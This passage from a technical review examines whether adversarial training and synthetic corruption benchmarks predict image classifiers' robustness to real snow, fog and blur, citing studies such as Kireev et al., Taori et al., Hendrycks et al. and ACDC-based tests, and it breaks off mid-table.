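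Even then, the developer needs some knowledge of the weather to decide which conditions belong in the set, though it can be much rougher than the knowledge an average requires. To choose between models A and B on average error, the developer needs to know only whether fog occurs in more or less than 4.3% of hours, not its exact frequency.

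## Does robustness to attack carry over to weather?

The three views imply different results for a network trained only against attacks. If weather and attack differ in kind, there is no particular reason to expect such training to help in snow or fog. If they expose the same weakness, it should help with both. On the third view, it should help to the extent that the training attacks resemble bad weather. In experiments with artificial corruptions, such training greatly improves performance on noise, slightly improves it on snow and frost, and clearly worsens it on fog.

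### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label, δ is a change to the image and ε, the *radius*, is the largest change allowed. The maximum stands for an attacker who finds the worst change to each image, and the developer minimises the average loss under those changes. In practice, training alternates between the two:

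1. Take a batch of training images and set δ to zero or to a small random change.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Move δ a step in that direction. If δ is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example ten times. For a very small radius, one step is enough.
5. Adjust the parameters so that the network is more likely to give the altered images their original labels.
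6. Take the next batch and compute new changes against the adjusted network.

Some researchers use the term more loosely. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it to training on common corruptions such as blur, apparently without any search for the worst change.

### Gains in noise, losses in fog

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean radius of 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would shift each colour value by about half a level on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. Averages across several corruptions are calculated from the published results for each one.

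| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Blur (4 types) | 74.8 | 83.2 |
| Snow | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 86.9 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 |
| Elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | 80.1 | 89.0 |
| All 15 | 74.6 | 83.4 |

Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training helped in all four groups of corruptions, but their figures don't quite support this for weather. If brightness is counted as weather, as in ImageNet-C, the weather average falls slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the loss in fog outweighs the gains in snow and frost. The digital group improves from 79.2% to 82.6% despite a 13-point loss on contrast.

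The radius makes a large difference:

| Radius | Fog | Contrast | Frost | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 88.5 | 76.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| 0.1 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 86.9 | 83.4 |
| 0.5 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 71.5 | 73.7 |

Performance on fog and contrast drops even at the smallest radius and keeps dropping as the radius grows. Average performance across all corruptions peaks at a radius of 0.1, but research on attacks commonly uses 0.5. A developer who picks the network most robust to attacks will therefore usually miss the one most robust to corruptions.

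The same pattern appears when the limit applies to each colour value separately. A limit of one level gave 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while the usual limit of eight levels gave 73.8%, slightly less than ordinary training. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. According to Kireev and colleagues, those studies used published networks without adjusting the limit. But the limit can't fully explain the disagreement, because Ford and colleagues saw an average gain at eight levels with a larger network.

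Adversarial training also made the network's confidence more reliable. On corrupted images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points. This matters if a car uses that confidence to decide when to slow down or warn the driver.

### Fine detail and broad variation

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues offer an explanation for the losses in fog in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form fine texture and grain. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

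Ordinary networks use both fine detail and broad, low-frequency variation. Yin and colleagues removed so much low-frequency content from ImageNet photographs that people could hardly see anything in them, yet a network trained on such images still classified half of them correctly. They hypothesize that noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad variation. Noise then affects the network less, but fog disturbs the broad variation it still uses.

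To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, always at the same strength, and recorded the error rate for each pattern. They compared three networks:

- The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.
- The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but somewhat more than the ordinary network at the very lowest.

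In a second test, they added random noise from a narrow band around the lowest frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With noise from the highest frequencies, it made the most errors of the three.

In a third test, the researchers put a filter in front of a network to remove fine detail and trained the network without noise or attacks. It did better than the ordinary network on images with noise or blur and worse on images with fog or altered contrast, as the hypothesis predicts. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83%, compared with 81% for adversarial training and 77% for ordinary training, so a simple filter can raise average accuracy at least as much as adversarial training does.

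Which network does better depends on the scoring. Yin and colleagues calculated the mean corruption error (mCE) with the ordinary network as the baseline, so that network scores 100. The adversarially trained network scored 108, which is worse, although its average accuracy was 4 points higher. Its error rate in fog was 27%, compared with 10% for the ordinary network, which gives a corruption error of 270. In shot noise its error rate was 17%, compared with 32%, for a corruption error of 53. The mCE is based on relative changes in error, so a large relative loss on an easy corruption affects it more than it affects average accuracy.

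Sensitivity to low frequencies doesn't fully explain why networks do badly in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but can't ignore low frequencies because they carry most of the image's content.

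Another possible cause is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring areas of an image. A network that has learned to ignore small differences may also ignore the faint outline of a car. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) supports this indirectly. It finds that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and their captions, much less sensitive to subtle changes in pixels. The measurements used random noise on clean images, so the link to fog remains a guess.

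### Does the training need an attacker?

If training with random noise gave the same benefit, we could learn little about attacks from the gains. The comparison depends on how well the researchers tune the noise. Kireev and colleagues first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every training image. The network then did best at almost exactly that noise level and worse on cleaner or noisier images. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all such noisy images lie about 2.8 from the original, so the network gets little training on images closer to it, whereas adversarial training covers the whole ball within its radius.

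Leaving half of the images clean and using a stronger noise level of 0.1 raised the average accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, which is higher than adversarial training achieved.

Kireev and colleagues also tried a perceptual variant of adversarial training. It limits how much a change to an image can alter the activations inside a neural network, a measure that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. Finding the worst image within that limit is slow, so they changed the activations directly, without checking that any real image would produce them. Training took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method.

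The next table separates the three noise corruptions from the other 12, because the noise-trained networks had already seen Gaussian noise.

| Training | Noise | Other 12 | Fog | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9 | 80.1 | 88.5 | 74.6 |
| Noise on every image | 84.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 80.5 |
| Noise on half the images | 89.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 83.8 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
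| Perceptual adversarial | 84.8 | 84.0 | 76.7 | 84.1 |

On the other 12 corruptions, training with well-tuned random noise and both kinds of adversarial training performed about equally well, so searching for the worst change added almost nothing on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%, and the perceptual variant raised it to 48.8%. Training with noise on half the images raised it to 55.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 3 points.

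The loss in fog may be avoidable. AdvProp, another form of adversarial training, uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. These layers rescale the values inside the network, and only the clean set is used after training. AdvProp was 88.2% accurate in fog, almost the same as with ordinary training, and averaged 82.9% overall, but it still lost about 8 points on contrast.

### From corruptions back to attacks

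Robustness to corruptions carries over to attacks even less reliably. Noise training moderately improved resistance to attack in Ford and colleagues' experiments but barely improved it in Sutton and colleagues'. The filter that removes fine detail matched noise training on corruptions, but it should help little against attacks. Yin and colleagues point out that an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so if a defence blocks fine detail, an attacker can search among broader patterns instead. This also explains why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail too, failed as a defence.

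Training with a radius of 0.1 improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with artificial snow, even though the snow moves an image a distance of 2.9 to 12.2, depending on severity. But robustness to attack doesn't extend far beyond the radius used in training, so a network can handle a snowy image 12 away from the original and still fail on an attacked image 0.2 away.

Training on a vast number of captioned images made CLIP, for example, considerably more robust to many distribution shifts, including common corruptions. But in *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process images, and measured how well its captions agreed with human ones. Its score fell from 126.5 on unaltered photographs to 5.8 after an attack that could change each colour value by at most two levels.

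### Attacks on foggy images

An attacker can also alter an image that is already foggy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, examined whether resistance to attack survives such a shift. They took 706 networks trained against attacks, applied the 15 standard corruptions to the test images, and then attacked the corrupted images. They also attacked images from other collections, such as new photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object.

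When attacks could change each colour value by at most eight levels, the share of attacked images that CIFAR-10 networks classified correctly fell by an average of 18 percentage points under these shifts. It fell by 30 points in fog and 32 in low contrast, but by only 9 in Gaussian noise. Fog therefore makes these networks easier to attack, in addition to reducing their accuracy without an attack.

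Networks that resisted attack better on clean images also lost more percentage points of accuracy under attack when the images were shifted. The best network's accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% on clean images to 44.4% on shifted ones, while a much weaker network's fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. In proportion, though, the best network lost less (37%, compared with 42%) and stayed well ahead, so the progress on clean images did carry over.

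On ImageNet, gains in robustness to attack barely carried over to foggy images. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results and found that a 10-point gain in robustness on clean images was associated with a gain of only about 1 point in fog. If the trend continued, an ImageNet network that withstood every attack on clean images would withstand only 43% of attacks on shifted images. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any existing network, so it is better evidence about current methods than about what is possible.

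Noise can also cause unexpected drops in accuracy. One network correctly classified 60.9% of clean images under attack, but this accuracy fell by 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise. An average over hundreds of networks therefore doesn't replace testing the one a developer wants to use.

### Newer networks and real tasks

Most of the evidence on individual corruptions comes from small networks and low-resolution images. Gains on such networks have become small. For example, in *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), a new form of adversarial training improves average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.57 percentage points over the standard form.

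For vision-language models, researchers have mainly studied attacks. A common remedy is to fine-tune CLIP briefly on attacked images, which raised LLaVA's caption score under the two-level attack from 5.8 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues instead trained LLaVA to work with large encoders that had been adversarially trained on web-scale data. The largest version scored 89.7 under the same attack, but on unaltered photographs it scored 110.4, below the original's 126.5. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) confirms that LLaVA with the original CLIP almost completely fails under an eight-level attack, and the paper's fine-tuning method beats an earlier one by 1.8 points on captions.

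Malik and colleagues report that their models also became more resilient to common corruptions. This suggests large-scale adversarial training may avoid some of the losses seen in small networks. But their encoders also differ from CLIP in design and training data, so the improvement may not come from adversarial training.

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that recognise traffic signs in snow and rain. One network trained on random weather from a generator that had learned how weather alters images, and another trained on the generated weather that harmed its performance most. Both did better than networks given ordinary training or standard adversarial training. Training on worst-case weather gave the best results in both snow and rain, but its advantage over random weather was not statistically significant, and random weather required less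 computation.

### An experiment to decide between the views

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast changes, and CLIP's accuracy collapses under attack. Both results favour the view that weather and attack differ in kind. Noise and most kinds of blur support the opposing view, that the two share a weakness, because adversarial training with a tiny radius brings large gains on them. Snow and frost support it only partly. Training with random noise does about as well, so the gains don't depend on an attacker. The traffic-sign results suggest that developers should train on weather, but they give only weak support for searching for the worst-case weather.

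In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train the same network in four ways with equal computation: on random pixel noise, worst-case pixel changes, random simulated weather, and worst-case simulated weather. They would tune the strength of each on separate data, then test all four networks and an ordinary one on pixel attacks, a search over simulated weather, and photographs of real snow and fog.

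If weather and adversarial attacks are different kinds of problem, training on pixel attacks should help against those attacks but do little in real fog. If both expose the same weakness in a network, a network trained on worst-case pixel changes should outperform an ordinary one in real fog, and by a larger margin than a network trained on random noise does. If developers should prepare for the worst weather, training on worst-case weather should work better than training on random weather in the thickest and rarest real conditions.

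The last comparison would need up to about 6,500 photographs of thick fog to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 22%. The real-fog test that Sakaridis and colleagues used in 2017 had 101 photographs.

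## Do synthetic corruptions predict performance in real weather?

Most of the snow and fog in the experiments on adversarial training was artificial. Those results matter for a car only if a network that performs well in artificial weather also performs well in real weather. A corruption score might predict which of two networks will make fewer errors in real fog, how much an improvement in the score will reduce those errors, or the error rate itself. The evidence is strongest for ranking networks, and it is stronger for blur and snow than for fog.

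### Effective robustness

An accurate network tends to beat a less accurate one on almost any set of images, so a high score in fog doesn't show that it is particularly good at fog. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two. They take networks that had no special robustness training and plot each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on ordinary images. A line fitted to these points gives the shifted accuracy β(a) to expect from a network with ordinary accuracy a. A network's *effective robustness* is its distance above or below that line:

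ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

Suppose network A classifies 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones correctly, while network B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. If the line predicts 65% accuracy on shifted images for a network with A's ordinary accuracy and 78% for one with B's, then A's effective robustness is +10 percentage points and B's is −2. B makes slightly fewer errors on the shifted images only because it is more accurate on ordinary ones.

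High effective robustness alone doesn't make a method useful. In a test with video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 scored 4.3 points above the line on average, but they were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 because the training had reduced their general accuracy so much. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much a method changes the same network's accuracy on shifted data, and ask that a method improve both.

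### 204 networks and hardly any weather

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks in 213 settings. They call a shift synthetic if somebody has modified existing images in order to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their synthetic shifts include the ImageNet-C corruptions and several pixel attacks. They use seven natural shifts:

- ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set
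- ObjectNet, which shows household objects in many different scenes
- single frames from two video collections
- the worst result among up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, for the same two collections
- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them

They then calculated the correlation between effective robustness on each synthetic shift and effective robustness on each natural one. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table gives some of the results, including one of the two video collections; the other shows a similar pattern.

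| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Pixel attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |

No synthetic test correlates highly with all seven natural shifts. The negative correlation for fog probably comes from the adversarially trained networks, which do well on neighbouring frames relative to their accuracy but badly in fog.

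Even a large gain in accuracy on synthetic corruptions may not improve accuracy on new photographs. Training one ResNet-50 with two strong augmentation methods raised its average accuracy on the corruptions from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points, so it did no better there than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Another ResNet-50, trained on artificial fog, scored 0.83 points below what its ordinary accuracy predicts on ImageNetV2, and its average accuracy on the corruptions was about 4 points lower than that of a comparable network trained without fog.

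None of the seven natural shifts tests weather, so the results don't show whether artificial fog predicts performance in real fog. They are good evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of robustness in general. There is no obvious reason why a network that can recognise objects through snow should also recognise a chair from an unusual angle, as ObjectNet requires. The correlations with single video frames are higher, perhaps because video contains more blur and compression than photographs. Taori and colleagues say that their averages don't rule out that a specific corruption predicts a specific natural shift.

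### Real blur

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared networks' results on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr with their results on the four artificial blurs in ImageNet-C. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 trained in different ways. AugMix blends several altered copies of each training image, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network with altered weights.

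| Training | Clean images | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 35 | 41.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 46 | 45.6 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 45 | 45.8 |
| Both | 75.8 | 55 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial | 53.8 | 26 | 28.4 |

The ten networks rank in nearly the same order on artificial blur as on real blur, and the correlation between the two is about 0.88. General accuracy can't explain the gain from combining AugMix and DeepAugment, because that network is slightly less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one.

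Training with both augmentations raised accuracy by 20 points on artificial blur but only 7 on real blur. The artificial test underestimated the ordinary network's accuracy on real blur by about 6 points and overestimated the augmented network's by about the same amount. A developer using it to choose between the two would still have picked the better one. The real photographs cover only 100 of the 1,000 classes, so part of the difference between artificial and real results may come from the choice of subjects.

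Hendrycks and colleagues found a second case of transfer on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining the two augmentations reduced the error rate there from 63.9% to 53.2% but barely changed it on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Taori and colleagues checked this result and agree that the gain is real, with an effective robustness of 10.2 points.

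On two other natural shifts, augmentation hardly helped. Networks trained to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs had about twice the error rate on French ones, 56.7% with ordinary training and 55.4% with AugMix. On clothing photographs with changed size, viewpoint and zoom, networks mostly improved in line with their improvement on ordinary images. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps when a shift changes texture and fine image structure, but not when it changes what the objects are like. Falling snow and sensor noise mostly change texture and fine structure, but a street under settled snow may be more like the French shops.

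### Similar corruptions and unfamiliar ones

The results may disagree because training helps with whatever looks like the training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of each picture and tested them on motion blur. The training images included no motion blur, but overlaid copies look much like it, and accuracy improved. Training with altered colours did not improve accuracy. The usual rule against training on the test corruptions still allows training on images that resemble them.

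To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues apply an image change t to a set of pictures and record the average shift f(t) that it causes in a network's internal features. The *minimal sample distance* between a training method and a corruption c is

MSD = min_a ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

where E[f(c)] is the average over random versions of the corruption and a runs over 100,000 random samples of the training method. The formula uses the closest sample, not the average one, because networks can learn from rare examples. In one test, a network handled impulse noise well even when only a tiny share of its training images contained any.

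For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance was clearly associated with fewer errors. The measure was a poor predictor for brightness and didn't predict how the AutoAugment method performs in fog, so it may be least reliable for changes that affect the whole image.

If these methods help because their training images resemble the test corruptions, their gains should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including warps, sparkles and checkerboards, and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They adjusted the set so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on it as on ImageNet-C. The table shows how many percentage points each method cuts from the error rate of ordinary training. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

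| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its advantage on the new set of corruptions. AugMix, which varies its training images in more ways, keeps more than half. Networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation show no consistent decline, which suggests that the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

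Mintun and colleagues, who did not test real weather, suggest that Taori's and Hendrycks's groups may have reached opposite conclusions because one group's natural images resembled the synthetic ones more closely than the other's did. If so, a developer who wants to predict performance in fog would do better to look for the synthetic corruption most similar to real fog, even if it isn't the one labeled "fog".

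### Which corruptions to include

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for sets of corruptions that predict robustness to several natural shifts at once, because a benchmark designer often doesn't know which shift a network will meet. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how far training on one helps with the other. If training on blur improves a network's robustness to blur by 30 points and training on noise improves it by 15, noise training achieves half of what blur training does against blur. If blur training also achieves 30% of what noise training does against noise, the pair's *overlapping score* is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

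A clustering program then grouped the corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is mixed. To check these categories, Laugros and colleagues tested 21 networks on every corruption. The results had an average correlation of 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for those in different categories.

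They propose three criteria for a good selection:

- It represents as many categories as possible.
- It takes about the same number of corruptions from each.
- It is large.

To test these criteria, they generated 1,000 random selections of each type and compared the 21 networks' accuracy losses on these selections with those on five sets of natural images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

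| Categories | Corruptions from each | Total | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted the natural results about as well as twelve from four. When Laugros and colleagues spread selections of twelve corruptions less and less evenly across categories, the correlation with natural results fell from 0.740 to 0.680. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both had average correlations of about 0.70 or less, although they predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the new selections did.

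These correlations are much higher than most that Taori and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Laugros and colleagues compare the raw loss of accuracy, without removing the part that a network's ordinary accuracy already predicts. Again, none of the natural-image tests covers weather. A varied selection of corruptions suits someone who expects an unknown mixture of shifts, but for a car that will mainly drive in fog, a few realistic fog corruptions may predict performance better than 18 varied ones.

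### Real snow and fog on the road

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) allows a direct test. It contains street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night, each matched with a photograph of the same place in clear conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used it to test networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All the networks had been trained on Cityscapes, which shows similar streets in ordinary weather. The researchers measured the average overlap between predicted and correct regions on ACDC and on Cityscapes images altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity.

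| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Measured by squared correlation, networks' results on artificial snow account for about 75% of the variation in their results in real snow, while results on artificial fog account for only 12% of the variation in real fog. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain.

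Agnihotri and colleagues say that the artificial fog doesn't accurately represent real atmospheric distortion. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, which is consistent with their claim. But the artificial snow has equally unrealistic features and still predicts performance well. How realistic a corruption looks to a person evidently doesn't determine whether it affects a network the way real weather does.

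The study lists 26 network configurations trained on Cityscapes. If all of them entered the comparison and were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The difference between snow and fog is probably real, but artificial frost may have predicted real fog better than artificial fog did by chance. Many of the networks are larger or smaller versions of the same design, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is greater.

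The average correlation of 0.759 looks stronger than it is for two reasons. First, Agnihotri and colleagues don't control for accuracy in clear weather, so differences in the networks' overall ability raise the correlation. Ranking the networks by their clear-weather scores might have worked almost as well. Second, a correlation doesn't measure how close the artificial scores are to the real ones. If three networks score 30, 40 and 50 in artificial snow and 60, 65 and 70 in real snow, the correlation is perfect even though every artificial score is at least 20 points too low.

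Agnihotri and colleagues still conclude that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions to compare networks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same argument, but it isn't independent support because Agnihotri and colleagues used the SemSegBench software for their tests. Their figures for fog and night are evidence against the conclusion.

### Does more realistic fog help?

More realistic simulated fog might better predict performance in real fog, but realism is hard to judge. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge. In its examples, a fog filter from a widely used software library fails because it adds the same white haze across the whole image. The library's snow filter washes out the colours without adding any visible snow. An image generator produces convincing fog that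 thickens with distance, but it also deletes a car and a van from the street. A network that correctly reports no car there would lose points because the label still includes one.

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) presents Clear2Fog, a more careful simulation that adds matching fog to camera images and lidar recordings. It uses the photograph itself to estimate the distance at every pixel, so that distant buildings and the sky also disappear, and it removes the blue or green tint that some earlier simulations give the fog. In 440 comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established method 93% of the time.

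Simulated fog was much less useful for training. Mohamed and Huang trained object detectors on simulated fog and then on real fog. At the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, these detectors did worse in real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone. At a learning rate ten times higher, they did better, but by at most 1.2 points of average precision. Apparently, the usual rate was too low to undo what the detectors had learned from the simulated images. Training with fog of varying density took only 75% as many images as training with one fixed density to reach statistically indistinguishable results.

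This experiment shows that simulated fog can look right to people and still differ from real fog in ways that affect a network. Because it concerns training, not testing, it doesn't show whether Clear2Fog would rank networks correctly. Training on the simulated lidar fog of Hahner and colleagues also helped only a little in real fog.

### What a corruption score supports

If one network clearly beats another on artificial snow or blur, it will probably also do better in real snow or blur, provided the scenes and the task are similar. A lead on artificial fog is much weaker evidence of a lead in real fog. Developers should expect any gain to be smaller in real conditions than in the test, especially if the training images resembled the test corruptions.

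Predicting a network's error rate on a real road from its score on synthetic corruptions would require paired recordings. A fixed camera would photograph the same street in clear air and in fog while an instrument measured the visibility. Researchers would then add simulated fog of the measured density to the clear pictures and run the network on the clear, simulated-fog and real-fog pictures. If it found 90% of the parked cars in clear air, 70% in simulated fog and 60% in real fog, the simulation would reproduce 20 points of the 30-point drop seen in real fog. Parked cars, signs and buildings suit this test best because moving traffic differs between recordings.

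ACDC's matched photographs already come close to this design. Agnihotri and colleagues added their corruptions to Cityscapes images instead, so their comparison mixes the effect of the weather with other differences between the two datasets. Adding the corruptions to ACDC's own clear photographs would largely avoid this problem, provided both photographs in each pair have labels.

The test would also need many networks of different designs. With 26 networks, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.76 runs from 0.53 to 0.89. With 100 independent networks, it would narrow to between 0.66 and 0.83. The snow recordings should include one set taken while snow is falling on bare streets and another taken after it has settled, because most simulators imitate only falling flakes.

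## Training on more varied data

A developer who wants a model to cope with snow can put snow, or something that resembles it, into the training data. Because weather doesn't react to the model, this progress lasts. The training data doesn't even need to contain each kind of weather in the right proportion. Let r(c) be the share of training images that show condition c, q(c) its share in actual use, and e(c) the model's error rate on new images in that condition. Then

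Σ q(c)·e(c) ≤ max_c [q(c)/r(c)] · Σ r(c)·e(c)

The left side is the error rate in use. The sum on the right is the error rate on new images with the same mix of conditions as the training data. Suppose the sum is 1% and fog makes up 2% of the training images. If the car drives in a region with 10% fog, and no other condition becomes more than five times as common as in training, its error rate can't exceed 5%.

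The same formula gives no useful guarantee against an attacker who acts after the model is trained. If every possible change to an image counts as a separate condition, the attacker can use a single change every time. If that change made up one billionth of the training data, the ratio q/r is a billion and the limit is too high to be useful. Adding the change to the training data helps only until the attacker finds another.

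The limit also disappears for a weather condition that is missing from the training data, because r(c) is then zero. The model may still handle that condition well, but only if something it learned from other images applies to it.

### One noise at a time

In early experiments, training networks on one kind of image distortion did little to help them handle others. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) describes networks that were each trained on a single kind of distortion in pictures from 16 classes. This training slightly improved performance on a few other distortions and worsened it on the rest. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true.

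Training on many distortions at once didn't make a network reliable on new ones. One network learned to handle all eight distortions in its training data, but its accuracy on a noise left out of training was only 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had already pointed out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so no developer can list them all. People generalise to distortions they have never seen, which suggests a network could too.

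### Well-tuned noise and learned noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got much better results from ordinary Gaussian noise. They further trained a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, on batches of half clean and half noisy images. The noise worked best at a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. They suggest that the 2018 experiments failed because the noise in them was far more severe.

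Ford and colleagues had found only a small benefit, but they trained a different network from scratch and added noise of varying strength to every image. Kireev and colleagues later confirmed on CIFAR-10 that leaving half the images clean helps.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that a second network, the generator, learns to produce:

1. The generator turns random numbers into noise. It treats each pixel separately, so the noise at one pixel doesn't depend on its neighbours or on the picture.
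2. Training adjusts the generator to make the classifier fail as often as possible, while the overall size of the noise stays fixed.
3. Training adjusts the classifier on batches with 50% clean images, 30% with noise from the current generator and 20% with noise from earlier versions of it.
4. At regular intervals a new generator starts from scratch, in case the old one has stopped finding harmful noise.

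The earlier noise in step 3 keeps the classifier from forgetting what it has learned. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about 2 points lower. The opponent here can choose only one random process for all images, whereas in standard adversarial training it computes a separate change for each image.

The table compares the results for ResNet-50. The last column leaves out the three noise corruptions, because the noise-trained networks' training data included similar images. "Stylised images" are training photographs repainted in the style of artworks.

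| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
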